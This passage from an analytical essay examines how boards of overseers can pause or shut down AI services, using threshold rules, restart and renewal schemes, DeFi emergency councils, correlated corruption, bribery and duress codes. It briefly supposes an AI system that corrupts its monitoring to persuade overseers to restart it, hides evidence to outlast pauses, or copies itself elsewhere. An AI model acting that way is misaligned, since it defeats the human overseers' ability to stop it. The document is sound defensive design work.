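If honest overseers never make mistakes, corrupted ones can do the following:

| Corrupted overseers | If the service is safe | If the service is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One | Pause it for up to 24 hours in every 720 (3.3%) | Nothing; any honest overseer can pause it and three can confirm |
| Two | Pause it for up to 48 hours in every 720 (6.7%) | Nothing, though all three honest overseers must now confirm |
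| Three | Stop it indefinitely | Refuse to confirm the stop, or end the pause at once |

The staged rule therefore tolerates as many rogue overseers as a majority rule does before they can force a long needless stop, but it also lets any honest overseer act immediately. The drawback is the downtime that one or two rogue overseers can cause.

These figures depend on counting the 30 days from the start of the last pause and giving each overseer a separate allowance. If the limit applied to calendar months, a rogue could pause the service on the last day of one month and again on the first day of the next. If all five overseers shared one pause a month, a rogue could waste it on a false alarm, and for the next 29 days the others would have no quick way to stop the service.

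Honest overseers can end a rogue's pause before the full day is up. Suppose the five overseers again take 5 minutes, 20 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 12 hours to read an alert and sign. If one of them pauses the service without cause, the third honest signature for a restart arrives after one hour or four, depending on which overseer is the rogue. Shorter outages also limit extortion. If an outage costs $10 million a day, the threat of a pause is worth at most $10 million, compared with $180 million when recovery takes 18 days.

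A day is also long enough to collect confirmations. Even if the two fastest overseers are corrupt and stay silent, the other three will have signed within 12 hours.

The staged rule also reduces the downtime caused by honest mistakes. With the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, five honest overseers stop a safe service at 22.6% of reviews under the any-one rule. If each stop lasted 18 days, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic did, downtime would average about four days per review. Under the staged rule, a false alarm stops the service for at most one day unless three overseers share it, and the average falls to about a quarter of a day.

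The overseers fail to pause for a danger only 0.03% of the time. Confirmation fails more often, because 5.8% of the time fewer than three of the five overseers recognize the danger. But they have a day to investigate before confirming. If that cut each overseer's chance of overlooking the danger from 20% to 5%, they would fail to confirm only 0.12% of the time, or 1.4% if one of the five were blocking.

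### Short attacks and lasting dangers

The limit of 3.3% of the month does not protect against an attacker who needs only a short outage at the right time. Suppose an AI system watches a hospital's network for intruders. A criminal who bribes one overseer to pause it may need only an hour to break in, and someone who has bet against the developer's shares may not need much longer. Two corrupted overseers could keep the system paused for a whole weekend.

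Shortening the pause helps only a little. If it lasted two hours, three signatures would arrive in time if every overseer was honest, because the third takes an hour. But if any one of the three fastest overseers stayed silent, the third signature would take four hours, and the service would restart before the others could confirm the stop. Where an outage of a few hours could kill people, the overseers might instead require two or three votes even for a pause, or make sure a backup can take over.

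The design also fails if the danger outlasts the pause. Three corrupted overseers can bring a dangerous system back by staying silent, because it restarts by itself after 24 hours. The same happens if three honest overseers are still unconvinced. The other two can pause the service one after the other, which gives them 48 hours to persuade a colleague, but then they can't pause it again for the rest of the month. An AI system that could hide evidence of its behavior for two days might outlast both pauses.

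### Who can restart a stopped system

One remedy for a danger that outlasts the pause is to change the default so that the service stays off until three overseers approve a restart. Three corrupted overseers who wanted to restart a dangerous system would then have to sign the approval, which would leave evidence. But three who wanted to keep a safe service off could do so by saying nothing, and an accident that put three honest overseers out of contact could have the same effect. This default suits a training run, where a long delay mostly costs money, better than it suits a service that hospitals depend on.

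There is also a case for requiring four votes, rather than three, to restart early. Suppose one honest overseer sees a real danger and pauses the service. If each of the other four overlooks the danger 20% of the time and then votes to restart, at least three of them will do so 2.7% of the time. If one of the four is corrupt and always votes to restart, the figure rises to 10.4%. Requiring four votes cuts these figures to 0.16% and 0.8%. Two corrupt overseers could then block an early restart after a needless pause, but the pause would still end after 24 hours. A longer stop is different, because under the same rule two overseers could keep a mistaken one in place until the order expired.

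*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* proposes a way to control who can lift a halt that an AI agent's own recovery procedure cannot clear. The agent's software assembles a record of the evidence, and a registered person adds a decision to resume, refuse or recalibrate. The person's signature covers both the evidence and the decision, so nobody can later attach the decision to different evidence. Important decisions can require *k* of *n* people to sign the same record.

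In the tests described earlier, the paper's program accepted none of 2,000 attempts to satisfy a two-signature rule with only one valid key. This result follows from the rule and does not show how hard it would be to bribe or threaten a second person. The paper's threat model explicitly excludes compromised key holders. In a separate experiment, 1,800 halts needed a signed decision. A preset formula made these decisions instead of a person, and under the default settings the decision was always to resume.

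A restart rule also has to prevent the reuse of old approvals. When the researcher submitted one valid approval 1,000 times within five minutes, the program accepted all 1,000. Once it checked that each incident number was new, it accepted only the first. Without this check and a time limit on approvals, an attacker could reuse the three signatures that ended last month's pause to end today's pause.

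Signatures cannot show that the evidence is true. The halted AI agent's own software assembles that evidence, so an agent that had corrupted its monitoring could persuade honest overseers to restart it.

### Permission that expires

Renewal rules require approval to continue even when nobody has raised an alarm, so a missing signature counts toward stopping. This changes which attackers leave evidence. An attacker who wants a needless stop can withhold a signature and blame a lost connection, while one who wants a dangerous system to keep running has to sign the approval.

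Aarne and Petrie propose a renewal scheme for AI chips with two thresholds. All the approvers must sign any new rules, but a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend existing ones. Without an extension, the rules expire after perhaps three months and the chips lock. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

The number of signatures needed for an extension creates a familiar trade-off. If *e* of *n* approvers must sign, then *n* − *e* + 1 can lock every chip by refusing, and *e* can secretly keep old rules in force after everyone has agreed to stricter ones. For three approvers the figures are:

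| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to lock the chips | Approvers needed to extend old rules secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If all three approvers must sign an extension, any one of them can demand concessions by threatening to shut down the industry. Requiring only two signatures removes that threat, but a single approver can still block new rules by refusing to sign them. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. The other states could keep their chips running by extending the old rules, but they could not change those rules without the cheating state's signature, and it would be the only state not bound by the old rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could make such agreements unacceptable to many important states.

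Letting any one approver sign an extension makes extortion hardest but secret extensions easiest. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version of the rules they are running and block any return to an older one. A state could get around the reporting by claiming that some chips had been lost in transit, and it could delay installing the new rules until everyone else had. Another suggestion is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature and blocks the signing of two conflicting extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

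If two signatures are needed, two of the three approving states could refuse to extend the rules unless the third gave them something. But refusing would also lock their own chips, so the threat is most believable when the third state depends on AI more than they do, or when they have found a way to keep their own chips running. The fallback to permanent basic rules would weaken the threat. Aarne and Petrie suggest that extensions might be unnecessary if the fallback covered most uses other than AI research.

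If a danger came to light at a random point in a 90-day permission term, chips that nobody could stop in another way would run for 45 more days on average. Shorter terms make stops faster but also make needless stops easier to cause. Petrie, whose design for AI chips uses licenses that last for days, notes that cutting the network would prevent new licenses from arriving. An attacker could therefore force a stop without corrupting anyone. Petrie suggests sending emergency licenses by satellite or carrying them to the data center on storage devices. Alternatively, a long renewal term could be combined with the staged rule, so that any overseer could still pause the system between renewals.

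### Emergency councils in decentralized finance

Decentralized finance offers lending and trading through programs on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. A thief who finds a flaw in one of these programs can steal the funds it holds in minutes. Many projects therefore let a small group pause the program but require more votes or more time to change it.

The speed of an emergency intervention depends on who has to agree to it. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents and verified the details of 52 emergency interventions. Fixed groups of key holders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes. Councils with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and full votes took days or weeks. But the councils had a higher average rate of containment, 54% against 38%. There were only nine council cases,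 though, and the incidents differed, so this does not show that slower groups make better decisions.

ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has rules close to the staged design. According to ZKsync's *Schedule 3*, its security council has eight members, all of them companies. The last two columns follow from the thresholds:

| Action | Votes needed | Corrupted members needed to force it | Corrupted members needed to block it |
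|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze for 12 hours | 3 of 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Freeze for 7 days | 6 of 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Unfreeze early | 6 of 8 | 6 | 3 |

Three corrupted council members could freeze the network for 12 hours and prevent the freeze from ending early. They could also block a needed week-long freeze. An emergency change to the system requires the agreement of six council members, five members of a separate body called the Guardians, and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation. After the council has used both kinds of freeze, it cannot freeze the network again without such a change.

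In April 2026 ZKsync's token holders cut the council from 12 members to eight. They reduced the other thresholds in proportion but deliberately left the short freeze at three votes, according to the ZKsync Security Council (2026). Three corrupted members can therefore still force a short freeze, but it now takes only six to block one instead of ten.

The short freeze has had little testing. The ZKsync Security Council (2025) listed two emergency changes and one planned exercise in its first 14 months, but no freeze. When engineers found a flaw in August 2025, three members could have frozen the network, but ZKsync's *Incident Report* says they considered a freeze unnecessary. The higher threshold has not prevented action when members agree. ZKsync's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five precautionary patches that went through the emergency route.

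Some projects let one person trigger a pause. Under Eigen Foundation's *Technical Architecture*, as it stood in 2025, any one of eight key holders could pause its EigenLayer system, while safety-critical changes had to wait at least ten days. At Lido, which pools customers' ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, any one guardian can halt new deposits. Lido says this protects against collusion by a supermajority, because one honest guardian is enough to halt them.

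Lido also faced the problem that a danger can outlast the pause. Under Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, three of six committee members could pause withdrawals for 11 days. They could do this only once, and the power expired on March 1, 2026. Lido set the length of the pause at twice the time its token holders needed to respond, plus one day, which implies a response time of five days. But a later reform let users delay the token holders' decisions, so a vote could take longer than the pause.

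Lido's *LIP-28* therefore lets five of the same six people make a pause indefinite, but only if a pause is already in force and users are delaying decisions in this way. It justifies the higher threshold on the grounds that an indefinite pause lasts longer and is less urgent. The drawback is that two silent members can block the extension, whereas blocking the original pause takes four.

The power to pause can also expire while a system is still at risk. In November 2025 a thief exploited a flaw in Balancer, a trading system. Elem and Talmon report that its operators could pause the newer pools of money, but the pause period had expired for some older pools, and the theft from those succeeded. They recommend ending a pause power only after the system has met set security milestones, and requiring councils to seek reauthorization periodically.

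Lido has since replaced its single-use pause mechanism with a permanent one. The committees that hold it must renew their authority by sending regular signals, according to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*. The signals show that a committee can still use its keys, but a bribed committee could send them as easily as an honest one. An honest committee that lost contact for too long would lose the power to pause.

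A fast freeze may still miss part of the target. During the Balancer theft, another network, Sonic, froze suspected accounts within two hours. Elem and Talmon found that 78.5% of the money there was still lost, because the thief had used signed permissions to move it from an account that was not frozen. An AI system that had already copied itself elsewhere would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

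The best-known intervention of 2026 relied on a high threshold. In April, thieves took $292 million from the project Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported that the security council of Arbitrum, another Ethereum network, froze $71 million of it. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly rewrote a core program so that it could send a transaction in the thieves' name, moved the money to a frozen address, and restored the program. Releasing the money would take a separate decision by Arbitrum's wider governance.

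Commenters on the announcement mostly approved, but several asked what would stop the council from using the same power in a less clear case. One said that the council's threshold was nine of twelve and that its method could impersonate any address. That threshold makes misuse hard, but nine corrupted members could rewrite the network as well as freeze money on it. Under the staged rule, an overseer can pause the AI service without the others' agreement but cannot alter it.

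## Whether overseers are corrupted separately or together

The calculations behind the case for a majority assumed that corrupting one overseer makes it no easier to corrupt the next. On that assumption, if each of five overseers has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are is about 0.008%. But if all five keep their keys on the same type of device, one flaw in that device could expose every key.

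A common cause is one event or pressure that corrupts several overseers at once. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of one that corrupts all five. Under a majority rule, the chance that an attacker can force a stop becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000078 = 0.00108

or about 0.108%. That is 14 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

| Stop threshold | Chance of a forced stop, separate corruption only | With the common cause added |
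|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.48% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.108% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 0.100% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.100% |

No threshold removes the added 0.1%, because an attacker who controls all five overseers can issue as many orders as any rule requires. The figures for blocking a stop are the same in reverse order. Adding overseers doesn't help if the common cause affects them too. With seven overseers and a threshold of four, the chance of a forced stop is still just over 0.1%. Keeping the original five and halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it to 0.058%.

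A common cause that corrupts every overseer does not change the best threshold given by the earlier formula, because it adds the same amount to the chance of both errors at every threshold. A common cause that corrupts only some overseers can change it. If the 0.1% event corrupted three particular overseers, raising the threshold from three to four would cut the chance of a forced stop from 0.108% to 0.004%, but raise the chance of a blocked stop from 0.108% to 0.48%.

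### Shared blind spots

Honest overseers can also fail together, for example because they all rely on the same test. Prifti and colleagues give a formula for this in their work on software validators. Let *p* be the chance that one validator misses a defect and *K* the number of validators. In a fraction *ρ* of cases the validators share a blind spot, so they either all miss the defect or all catch it. In the remaining cases they err independently. The chance that all *K* miss the defect is

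*ρ* × *p* + (1 − *ρ*) × *p*^*K*

If each validator misses 20% of defects, the results are as follows:

| Shared fraction *ρ* | All three validators miss | All five validators miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

When the correlation between validators' errors, *ρ*, is 1, three validators are no better than one. When *ρ* is 0.3, going from three validators to five lowers the miss rate only from 6.6% to 6.0%, and no number of validators can bring it below 6%. These figures apply most directly to the any-one rule, under which a stop is missed only if every overseer overlooks the danger. Five independent overseers would all overlook it 0.03% of the time, but a *ρ* of 0.1 makes this about 60 times as likely.

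The formula also works for corruption. In this model *ρ* equals the correlation between any two overseers. If each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, a correlation of 0.05 gives a 0.1% chance that a common cause corrupts them all. A correlation that weak would be hard to detect from a board's record, yet it makes the majority rule about 14 times as likely to be defeated.

Prifti and colleagues' simulation matched the formula, but both make the same assumption about shared blind spots, so the simulation tests the arithmetic and doesn't measure *ρ* in practice. They argue that validators using different methods would have a lower but nonzero *ρ*.

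### Listing the groups that can fail together

A rule that tolerates two corrupted overseers treats every pair alike. In *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998), Malkhi and Reiter replaced the number with a list of groups whose members might fail together. Such a list can include three overseers who share an employer and leave out three who have nothing in common. Hirt and Maurer had independently introduced an equivalent idea in 1997, as *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) points out.

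For machines that must agree on a result, the requirement of 3*f* + 1 participants then becomes the condition that no three listed groups together include every participant. A suitable set of quorums exists if and only if this condition holds, a result that *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) restates. Stop orders need a weaker condition, on two groups instead of three, for the same reason that they need only 2*f* + 1 overseers.

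Forcing and blocking can have separate lists. The forcing list contains each group that an attacker could get to sign false stop orders, and the blocking list contains each group it could keep silent. If honest overseers never make mistakes, a rule that withstands both attacks exists exactly when combining any group from one list with any group from the other always leaves out at least one overseer.

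To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a forcing group *F* and a blocking group *B* together include every overseer, so everyone outside *B* belongs to *F*. If the system is dangerous and *B* stays silent, the device must stop the system on orders from the overseers outside *B* alone. If the system is safe and an attacker controls *F*, the attacker can send orders from those same overseers. The device receives the same orders in both cases, so no rule can give the right result in both.

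If no such pair exists, this rule withstands both attacks: the device stops the system whenever, for some group *B* on the blocking list, everyone outside *B* has signed. If a listed group stays silent, the others sign and the system stops. To force a stop, a group *F* would have to contain everyone outside some *B*, but then *F* and *B* would together include every overseer, which contradicts the assumption.

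If the lists contain every group of up to *s* forcing overseers and every group of up to *l* blocking overseers, the condition becomes *s* + *l* < *n*, the same limit that an ordinary stop threshold reaches.

In *Interchain Timestamping for Mesh Security*, Tas, Han and colleagues (2023) use separate lists for machines that keep a shared record. They prove that even when messages arrive within a known time, no quorum may lie entirely inside a group whose corruption the record is supposed to survive. This corresponds to the necessary half of the condition above. When delays are unpredictable, the overlap between any two quorums must not lie entirely inside such a group either.

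Listing each kind of failure separately can show protection that a single count of corrupted overseers misses. In the earlier example of two copied keys and one unreachable overseer, three of the five overseers had a problem, yet a majority rule still worked. Similarly, Tas, Tse and Wang (2024) found in *A Circuit Approach to Constructing Blockchains on Blockchains* that a blockchain built from several others can remain secure even if up to two-thirds of them have failed in one way or the other, as long as neither kind of failure affects too many. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) likewise models participants who try to create contradictory results but don't want to halt the system.

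### Three overseers with one employer

Suppose the developer buys both the data-center company and the outside evaluator. Three of the five overseers now have the same employer, and an attacker who captures it can cast all three votes for or against shutdown. The attacker could instead corrupt the regulator or the users' body, but not both.

No stop threshold withstands all of these attacks. With a threshold of three or lower, the employer can force a stop, and with a threshold of three or higher, it can block one. Yet the condition on groups holds, because the employer's three overseers and either of the other two still leave one overseer out. The rule from the proof would stop the service in either of these cases:

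- The regulator and the users' body both sign.
- All three of the employer's overseers sign, along with either the regulator or the users' body.

In effect, the employer has one vote out of three, and a stop takes two.

The rule still has a weak point. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), which analyzes networks whose members choose whom to rely on, recommends finding the smallest groups whose failure would prevent any result. One such group here is the regulator and any one of the employer's overseers, because the employer's vote requires all three signatures. If two of the three signatures were enough, an attacker who had corrupted the regulator would need to silence two of the employer's overseers to block a stop, but would need only two, instead of three, to force a stop.

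If the employer would only want to keep the service running, its three overseers belong only on the blocking list. A plain threshold of 2 of 5 would then be enough, because the regulator and the users' body could together stop the service without the employer, and neither could alone. But this relies on guessing the attacker's motive correctly, and a competitor that broke into the employer's offices might want to force a stop.

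In some cases no voting rule works, and the board's membership has to change. If the government that runs the regulator also funds the users' body, an attacker might corrupt those two together, and the only other members are the employer's three. Replacing the evaluator with one that neither the employer nor the government controls leaves two pairs and an independent fifth member, so a 3-of-5 rule again withstands the corruption of either pair.

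Drawing up the lists is harder than applying them. Five overseers can form only 31 groups, few enough to check by hand, but the lists may miss a group linked by a hidden loan or a shared supplier. The overseers may also disagree about which groups are plausible. *APBFT* (Jonathan, 2025) observes that independent operators often cannot agree on one set of assumptions about failure, and studies protocols in which each participant keeps its own list. Separate lists don't solve the problem for a single AI service, because the device has to apply one rule for everyone.

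### Thefts from shared-key systems

Thieves have stolen from cryptocurrency projects that required several signatures by exploiting a single weakness that gave them several signatures at once. In March 2022 they took about $620 million from Ronin, a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals required five of nine keys, so the system could withstand the theft of any four. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four keys. It could also obtain a signature from a fifth key holder, Axie DAO, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in 2021. Because that permission was never revoked, breaking into Sky Mavis gave the thieves all five signatures.

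Radiant Capital, a lending project, lost about $50 million in October 2024. Any three of its eleven signers could approve a change to its programs. Malware on at least three developers' computers showed them ordinary transactions while their signing devices received malicious ones. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion although nobody had stolen its signers' keys. Attackers had tampered with the website of Safe, the wallet service the signers used, and enough signers to meet the threshold approved what they thought was a routine transfer. A higher threshold might not have helped, since the other signers would have used the same website.

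Overseers of an AI system could be open to similar attacks. If all five relied on one monitoring screen, an attacker who controlled it could get five genuine stop orders by showing a false alarm, or prevent any by hiding a real danger. Leftover permissions like Axie DAO's are also a risk. For example, one overseer might let another sign for them during a holiday and forget to revoke the permission afterwards.

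A stop order should be harder to disguise than a cryptocurrency transaction, which can contain complicated instructions that are difficult to read on a small device. If a key can sign only stop orders, its owner at least knows what kind of order they are signing. Permission to continue or restart is easier to misrepresent, because overseers may sign it routinely and it may refer to a long record of evidence.

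All three thefts correspond to forcing, so they provide no evidence about how often attackers manage to keep key holders silent. Thieves also keep what they steal, whereas a needless stop can often be reversed and may earn an attacker nothing. Because the defense failed in all three cases, they cannot show how often shared keys prevent a theft.

### Insiders and extra guards

Institutional ties can corrupt a board without any break-in, and they can be entirely legal. A minister who fills one of five seats each year will have chosen a majority within three years. An evaluator may depend on the developer for most of its income, and a single law or court order may bind every overseer in one country. One party could use such ties to influence several votes, even if each overseer looks independent when considered alone. Personal threats can also reach several overseers at once, but they call for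 different defenses.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They warn managers against assuming that their own staff are trustworthy, that background checks will catch a traitor or that insiders will not conspire. In one of their examples, a group of insiders at a major Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1998, so a defense designed around one dishonest employee would not have been enough.

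These cases show that insiders do conspire, but not how often AI overseers would. Workers at one site know each other and can reach the same material, while overseers in separate institutions may never meet. The comparison fits best when several overseers share an employer.

Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. An additional guard may be an insider threat. Guards may also become less careful because they expect others to notice a problem, and managers who feel better protected may take greater risks.

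The danger from one more potential insider depends on what that person can do alone. An armed guard can do harm without anyone's agreement, and so can an overseer under the any-one rule. If each overseer has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, going from five to ten overseers raises the chance that at least one corrupt overseer can force a stop from 9.6% to 18.3%. Under unanimity, the chance that at least one can block a stop rises in the same way. Under a majority rule, additional independent overseers make it harder for corrupt ones to force or block a stop, so this part of Sagan's argument applies mainly when a common cause could corrupt both the newcomers and the existing members.

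Carelessness can weaken a majority too. If five honest overseers each overlook 20% of dangers, a majority vote misses 5.8% of needed stops. With seven equally careful overseers, it misses 3.3%. But if the larger board made each member slightly less attentive, so that each overlooked 25% of dangers, the vote would miss 7.1%, more than with five members.

### Diversity and its costs

The usual reply is to choose overseers who differ in, for example, their employers, funders and governments, the devices that store their keys, and the sources of their evidence. An attacker then needs a separate plan for each overseer.

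Choosing a more diverse group of overseers can be worthwhile even if each member is less trustworthy. Suppose five overseers decide by majority, each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, and there is a 0.1% chance that a common cause corrupts them all. An attacker then has a 0.108% chance of forcing a stop. With five independent overseers who are each twice as likely to be corrupt, the chance is only 0.060%. The advantage disappears when each independent overseer's chance of being corrupt reaches about 5%.

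Diversity also takes time and money. Separate monitoring means paying for several teams, and giving each one access to the AI system creates more places for attackers to break in. Overseers from rival companies or countries may be unable to share confidential evidence, and those from different professions may disagree about what counts as dangerous. Some will sign later than a close-knit group would, or not at all.

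Differences of interest can create a problem. Suppose three of the five overseers depend on the developer and might agree to block a stop, while the other two work for its competitors and might agree to force one. The two groups include everyone, so by the condition above no voting rule withstands both attacks. Replacing one of the three who depend on the developer with an overseer who depends on neither side would make a majority rule work, since each side would then have only two votes.

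## Threats and bribes against key holders

An attacker who finds no shared weakness to exploit has to bribe or threaten the overseers one by one. With a threshold of *k* of *n*, forcing a stop takes *k* successful approaches, and preventing a stop takes *n* − *k* + 1. The attacker chooses whom to approach, so the difficulty depends on the overseers who are easiest to bribe or threaten, not the average one.

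### The price of forcing and blocking

Suppose the five overseers have the following prices, in millions of dollars. A price can stand for a bribe or for the expense and risk of a credible threat.

| Overseer | Price of a false stop order | Price of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Users' body | 1 | 1 |
| Outside evaluator | 2 | 1 |
| Regulator | 6 | 5 |
| Data-center company | 10 | 2 |
| Developer's safety office | 20 | 1 |

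The developer and the data-center company earn money while the service runs, so their silence costs much less than their signatures. Adding up the cheapest overseers gives the cost of each attack:

| Stop threshold | Cost of forcing | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 19 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 39 | 1 |

Three false orders at the average price would cost $23.4 million, but an attacker who picks the cheapest key holders pays only $9 million. Doubling the developer's price would raise the attacker's cost only under unanimity. If the users' body were as expensive to buy as the regulator, the cost under a majority rule would rise from $9 million to $14 million.

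A majority rule withstands two corrupted overseers whether the attacker wants to force a shutdown or block one, but in this example blocking costs a third as much as forcing. Adding overseers can also make an attack cheaper. If two more overseers, each with a price of $1 million, joined the board and the threshold rose from three of five to four of seven, the board could withstand three corrupted overseers trying to force a shutdown instead of two, but the cost of forcing one would fall from $9 million to $5 million.

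Approaching more overseers also increases an attacker's risk of exposure. If each overseer has a 20% chance of reporting a bribe, independently of the others, the attacker can approach three without being reported about 51% of the time, and five about 33% of the time.

### Forced signatures and forced silence

A threat meant to keep an overseer from signing has to last as long as the danger does, because the overseer could sign at any moment, while a threat meant to make an overseer sign only has to work until the device counts the order.

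In other respects, it is easier to force an overseer to stay silent than to act. The overseer only has to hesitate, not do something plainly wrong, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the overseer was obeying someone or honestly disagreed.

The attacker may find it easier to check whether an overseer obeyed. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) describes a "forced-abstention attack", in which someone orders a voter not to vote. Nearly all the earlier electronic voting schemes it reviews were vulnerable, because an attacker could see who had voted. If the device publishes the stop orders it receives, the attacker can likewise see from a missing signature that a threatened overseer obeyed.

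### Court orders and government directions

Some pressure on overseers is legal. A minister may be able to direct the regulator to sign a stop order, and a court may forbid the data-center company to sign one while a lawsuit continues. Even an overseer who would refuse any bribe may obey a minister or a judge. Under unanimity, an injunction against one overseer is enough to keep the system running, while under the any-one rule, directing one overseer to sign is enough to stop it.

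A court may also let the authorities unlock the device that holds an overseer's key. *On Deniability and Duress* discusses *Minnesota v. Diamond*, in which a court held that taking a suspect's fingerprint to unlock a device did not violate the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, because a fingerprint resembles a blood or handwriting sample. The essay uses the case to argue for codes that signal duress, but such codes are a poor defense against lawful orders because a public institution could hardly plan to deceive a judge.

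An overseer who obeys a court is not necessarily corrupted, since the court may be restraining a rogue, but the counting device counts the vote the same way in either case. A published order lets other people challenge it, which was harder with the unpublished June 2026 order against Anthropic. Choosing overseers from several countries prevents one court from controlling them all, but it also gives more governments control of one vote each, a serious drawback where one vote can decide the outcome.

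### Paying only for a decisive vote

The prices above apply if the attacker pays every overseer who obeys. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an attacker can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing by promising a large payment only to members whose votes prove decisive.

Suppose an attacker wants three of the five overseers to order a needless stop. The stop would do each overseer $1 million of harm, and for now they care only about that harm and the money. The attacker promises each one $100 for signing, plus $1 million if the stop would not have happened without that overseer's order. Each overseer can then compare signing with staying silent:

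| Other overseers who sign | What signing changes | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Nothing; the service keeps running either way | $100 |
| Two | It causes the stop, which costs the overseer $1 million but earns $1,000,100 | $100 |
| Three or four | Nothing; the service stops either way | $100 |

Each overseer does better by signing in every case, so all five sign. Since only three orders were needed, the service would have stopped even if any one of them had refused. The attacker owes nobody the million and pays $500 in total for a stop that does the overseers $5 million of harm. Promising each other to refuse would not help the overseers unless they could enforce the promise, because each would still gain $100 by breaking it.

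Dal Bó finds that this works for any majority requirement short of unanimity. If all five must sign, withholding any one order prevents the stop, so every order is decisive and the attacker owes slightly more than $5 million.

Capture is therefore nearly free only if more overseers are corruptible than the threshold requires. If two of the five would never take a bribe, a 3-of-5 rule would make each of the other three decisive, and the briber would have to pay full price. If only one was incorruptible, achieving this would require a 4-of-5 rule.

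An attacker can use the same offer to buy silence, which reverses the effects of the two rules. Under unanimity, one silent overseer is enough to block a stop, so if all five stay silent, nobody's silence is decisive and the attacker pays almost nothing. Under the any-one rule, a stop is blocked only if all five stay silent, so every overseer's silence is decisive. Unanimity therefore prevents an attacker from forcing a stop almost for free, and the any-one rule prevents an attacker from blocking one almost for free. The thresholds between them prevent neither if every overseer is corruptible.

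The result depends on strong assumptions. Overseers must believe that the attacker will pay, and the attacker must be able to see who signed. If the attacker can offer only a fixed sum for each signature, or a sum that depends only on whether the service stops, bribing a majority of five overseers costs about $3 million. Overseers may also object to signing a false order, whatever its effect, because it troubles their conscience or because they could lose their jobs. If each needs $200,000 to overcome that reluctance, the attacker has to pay all five, for a total of $1 million.

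*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* cites testimony suggesting that the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bribed the others. A juror who believes this expects to have less influence on the verdict and may accept a smaller bribe.

One of Dal Bó's remedies is to let committee members vote secretly, before they decide, on whether to require unanimity. Faced with offers like these, they would choose unanimity, and the briber could no longer capture the committee at almost no cost. For an AI system, requiring unanimity for a shutdown would protect against a forced shutdown but let any one corrupted overseer block a needed one.

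### Secret votes and attributable votes

If overseers vote in secret, an attacker cannot pay only those whose votes were decisive, but the public also cannot tell which overseer abused the power to stop the system.

Dal Bó compares the cost of bribery under each arrangement. Let *h* be the harm that a bad decision does to each member and *c* the cost to a member of losing the post. If votes are secret, the public can judge only the committee as a whole and replaces everyone after a bad decision. If votes are public, it replaces only those who voted for that decision. For a majority of five, the cost of capture is

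- 3(*h* + *c*) with secret votes
- the smaller of 3(*h* + *c*) and 5*c* with public votes

Secrecy makes bribery more expensive whenever *c* is less than 1.5 times *h*. If *h* is $1 million and *c* is $200,000, secrecy raises the cost of bribery from $1 million to $3.6 million. If *c* is more than 1.5 times *h*, the costs are equal, and public votes have the advantage of removing dishonest members while keeping honest ones, assuming the public can recognize a bad vote.

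Publishing votes may deter attempts to force a shutdown but do little to deter attempts to block one, because a false stop order is easier to recognize than a vote withheld corruptly. It also lets an attacker confirm that a bribed overseer withheld their vote.

As a compromise, the device could announce only whether the service had stopped and give the signatures to an independent auditor. The auditor could then investigate abuse without showing a briber which overseers had obeyed. Overseers would also need a way to vote that left them no proof of their choice, since an overseer with a copy of a signed order could show it to the briber. Even then, the auditor would be a new target for bribes.

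### Duress codes

A duress code is a second password that appears to work but secretly signals that the user is acting under threat. Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, show that the usual version is easy to defeat. An attacker who knows the victim has one normal password and one panic password can demand both and use each in turn, since one of them must be genuine.

The two-password scheme works better against an attacker who must avoid setting off an alarm, because entering both passwords always sets one off. Even so, an attacker who forces the victim to write down both passwords and enters one at random avoids the alarm half the time.

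Clark and Hengartner propose locking an account if someone enters two different passwords within a short period. The lock lasts longer than the attacker can wait. This works against a robber at a cash machine. But an attacker who can come back repeatedly could trigger the lock on purpose, which would prevent the overseer from ordering a stop.

They suggest another scheme for persistent attackers, in which the real password is five dictionary words and any other five dictionary words signal duress, so the victim never runs out of panic passwords. Most typing errors would probably produce a non-word, which the system would reject. All of these schemes need a trusted server to recognize the signal. In the running example, the counting device could do this.

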